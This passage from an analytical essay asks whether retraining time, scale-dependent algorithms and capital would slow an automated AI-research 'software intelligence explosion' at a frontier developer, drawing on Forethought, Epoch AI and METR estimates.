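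Anthropic could use its whole fleet for research for 2.1 years without customers, or about two-thirds of it for 4.1 years with them, which is equivalent to the whole fleet for 2.7 years. Giving up customers would leave it with about a fifth less research compute overall, but more early on. That could be worthwhile if each early improvement made the next one faster, or if a rival was about to reach full automation first.

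Anthropic seems able to afford a short sprint. Six months without revenue in the year to September 2027 would cost it about $40 billion in compute commitments and other expenses, or a sixth of its savings. If a software intelligence explosion took six months, a lack of new capital would barely slow the company. If it took several years, Anthropic would have to win back its customers or persuade investors to replace the lost revenue. Many of those customers would by then have rebuilt their products around a rival's models.

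## Whether better software pays off without larger training runs

A developer that moves its chips to research still has to turn the results into better models. Some improvements, such as faster code for running a model, help at once. But a better training algorithm doesn't improve existing models, so the developer usually has to train a new one, which takes months however quickly AI researchers find the algorithm. The algorithm may also give its full benefit only in a training run too large for the installed hardware, and a larger run costs more money.

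### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Training runs, which can take three months or more, appear to be the most important slow step in AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. They know of no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress.

Tom Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His rough guess was that software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. But to double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve its training time. It can do that by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of training a better model. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so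 acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining matters more in faster explosions. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress without retraining, two would be needed with it. On the figures that Chan and colleagues use for the returns to research effort, the number of doublings needed would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. Progress still accelerates in both cases, because retraining adds only one software doubling to the number needed each time the pace doubles.

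Suppose a training run takes 90 days on the installed hardware, and each generation of algorithms halves the compute needed for a given capability. The developer can then either match the previous model in a shorter run or train a stronger model in the same 90 days.

| Generation | Equally capable model | Run of the same length | Gain split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 days | 90 days, effective compute of 1 | 90 days, effective compute of 1 |
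| Second | 45 days | 90 days, 2 | 64 days, 1.4 |
| Third | 23 days | 90 days, 4 | 45 days, 2 |
| Fourth | 11 days | 90 days, 8 | 32 days, 2.8 |

If the developer always chooses the quicker run, it trains the last three generations in 79 days but ends up with a model no better than its first. Always choosing the stronger model takes 270 days and gains about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. An even split takes about 140 days and gains about seven points. Davidson's calculation uses only one doubling in six for speed. It also assumes that training time falls in proportion to compute. If developers cannot divide short runs efficiently among their chips, the delay could be much longer.

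The 20% figure also assumes that developers have already shortened their training runs as progress sped up. Davidson modelled a sudden start as well, in which AI takes over the research while a frontier run still takes 100 days and algorithms improve about ten times as fast as they did in early 2025. The table shows how long software then takes to improve without limit in the model. In reality, it would improve only until it reached some other barrier.

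| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delay estimates are rough. The model adds computation to one growing training run instead of starting again with each new algorithm, so it may understate how much retraining from scratch slows progress. But it also gives half the compute to training, leaving only half for the search for algorithms, so some of the delay may come from having fewer chips for research rather than from waiting for training to finish.

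Developers can also improve a model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training of the same model, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they did in training. A developer could get better research from such a model by letting it think longer, though this would require more internal inference.

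Retraining does not require new capital, but capital has more time to affect a longer explosion. Chips ordered at the start would probably arrive too late for a five-month explosion, but many could arrive in time if retraining stretched it to 16 months. The slowest case in the table lasts 27 months, slightly longer than Anthropic could pay its bills without customers or new investment.

### Algorithms that work best in large runs

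A developer's new algorithms could need more hardware even if it shortens its training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines the sources of past algorithmic gains. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the leading language model design before the Transformer. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

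They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. A model's prediction error has a part that no training can remove. The remaining error fell with training compute as follows:

Transformer: remaining error ∝ compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: remaining error ∝ compute^(−0.067)

Tenfold more compute cuts the remaining error by 19% for a Transformer and by 14% for an LSTM. To keep up with a Transformer run that grows tenfold, an LSTM run would have to grow about 24-fold, so the Transformer's compute advantage becomes 2.4 times larger. This advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments.

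Gundlach and colleagues found one other innovation whose benefit depended on scale, the Chinchilla rule, published in 2022. In 2020, researchers had recommended that developers use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers instead increase model size and training data by about the same proportion. The two rules give similar results in smaller runs, but following the older one wastes more and more compute as runs grow.

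| Change | Estimated gain at the compute levels of 2023 | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| New rule for model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other changes included in the total | 2.6-fold | Treated as constant |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

The total of nearly twelve doublings corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat below the 2.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues quote for frontier scale. The two scale-dependent changes produced more than ten of those doublings. Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have been two discoveries becoming more valuable as training runs got larger.

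The exact numbers are uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress throughout that range. But the experiments did not compare data sets, and the study covers innovations only through 2023, before the recent advances in reinforcement learning.

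Scale dependence may also be more common than the table suggests. The 2.6-fold gain includes a constant twofold saving from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this design saved 7-fold and 20-fold, with savings that grew with the size of the run. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a weak model rarely solves a problem, leaving few successes to reinforce. No one has cleanly measured this effect.

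If these results are right, the returns to research effort are lower on fixed hardware than past data suggest. Growth of 1.5-fold a year produces about 55% as many doublings as growth of 2.1-fold. The average of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use would fall to about 0.8 if reduced by the same proportion, and that is too low for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden had already made a reduction of nearly this size, from 3 to 1.7, because researchers on fixed hardware would have no new scale to explore.

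### What fixed hardware would and would not rule out

A developer may already have enough hardware to benefit from an algorithm that depends on scale. If researchers had discovered the Transformer only in 2023, a developer using that year's hardware would have gained several hundredfold at once, compared with about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Today's frontier runs are larger still, so the next such discovery might produce a very large gain on installed chips, even if it would have looked unremarkable a few years ago.

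Forethought concludes that scale dependence can be evidence for or against continued software progress on fixed hardware. Past software progress would have been slower on fixed hardware, which suggests it would slow if hardware stopped growing. But each increase in scale may also make new algorithms worth finding, and AI researchers could explore the ones that today's hardware has only just made useful, though nobody knows how many there are.

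Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training compute, *T*, limits how far algorithmic efficiency, *A*, can raise capability, *C*:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*. The table compares this with the ordinary formula, *C* = *A* × *T*.

| *A* | *T* | Capability if *C* = *A* × *T* | Capability if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
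|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could keep producing better algorithms that the developer could not use. Doubling *T* would then quadruple capability, so new hardware would be worth more to the developer than it was before automation.

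The evidence does not support a limit this strict. Transformers were already several times as efficient as LSTMs in very small runs, and the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved, in combination, about the same proportion of compute at each size. The truth probably lies between the two formulas.

A developer could also increase *T* without buying chips. Final training runs use a minority of research compute, so the developer could assign them more chips, leaving fewer for experiments. It could also run them for longer on the same chips, but a run four times as large would then take a year instead of three months, delaying retraining.

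### Whether research would adapt to the hardware

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that past scale dependence would continue. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they would ever have, and they couldn't have tested them. If the stock of hardware stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that work better at the run sizes available to them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

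The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives this reply some support. Efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because the target stayed the same, the training runs needed to reach it shrank, so these improvements cannot have depended on larger runs. But GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and progress towards an old target may be easier than progress beyond the frontier.

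Anson Ho is more sceptical in his essay for Epoch AI. He thinks it is probably hard to find algorithms that greatly improve capabilities without more training compute, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. That objection is weaker if researchers have had little reason to look, but academic laboratories and small companies have had a reason because their compute has always been limited.

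Current AI systems do not seem able to sustain such a search alone. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns diminished much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents' result comes from a single run, and AI systems that could replace human researchers might do much better.

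### The evidence that would decide, and what it means for capital

Developers could test whether the gains from their newest algorithms depend on scale by training models of several sizes with and without them. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales and for the training compute of models released since 2024. Ho wants researchers to repeat the experiments on individual components with much larger training runs and to measure progress in post-training. To test whether research can adapt to working without larger runs, a developer could hold the size of its training runs constant and see whether a team of AI researchers keeps finding improvements.

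If new algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, a developer needs no capital for larger training runs during an explosion. If savings grow with scale but researchers can still find other improvements at a fixed scale, progress might slow while they change direction. Extra money would help, but the developer could continue without it. If savings grow with scale and researchers run out of improvements to find at a fixed scale, progress stops until the developer can train a larger model. Capital would then limit the explosion, unless chips were unavailable at any price.

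How soon that happened would depend on how much larger the runs had to be. Measured by cost, Anthropic's largest contracts would eventually supply about 2.6 times the compute it used in the third quarter of 2026. If final runs take about a tenth of its research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic could raise their share to four-tenths. Together, these would allow a run roughly ten times as large without new contracts, although the share left for other research would fall from nine-tenths to six-tenths. A second tenfold increase would require far more hardware than Anthropic has ordered.
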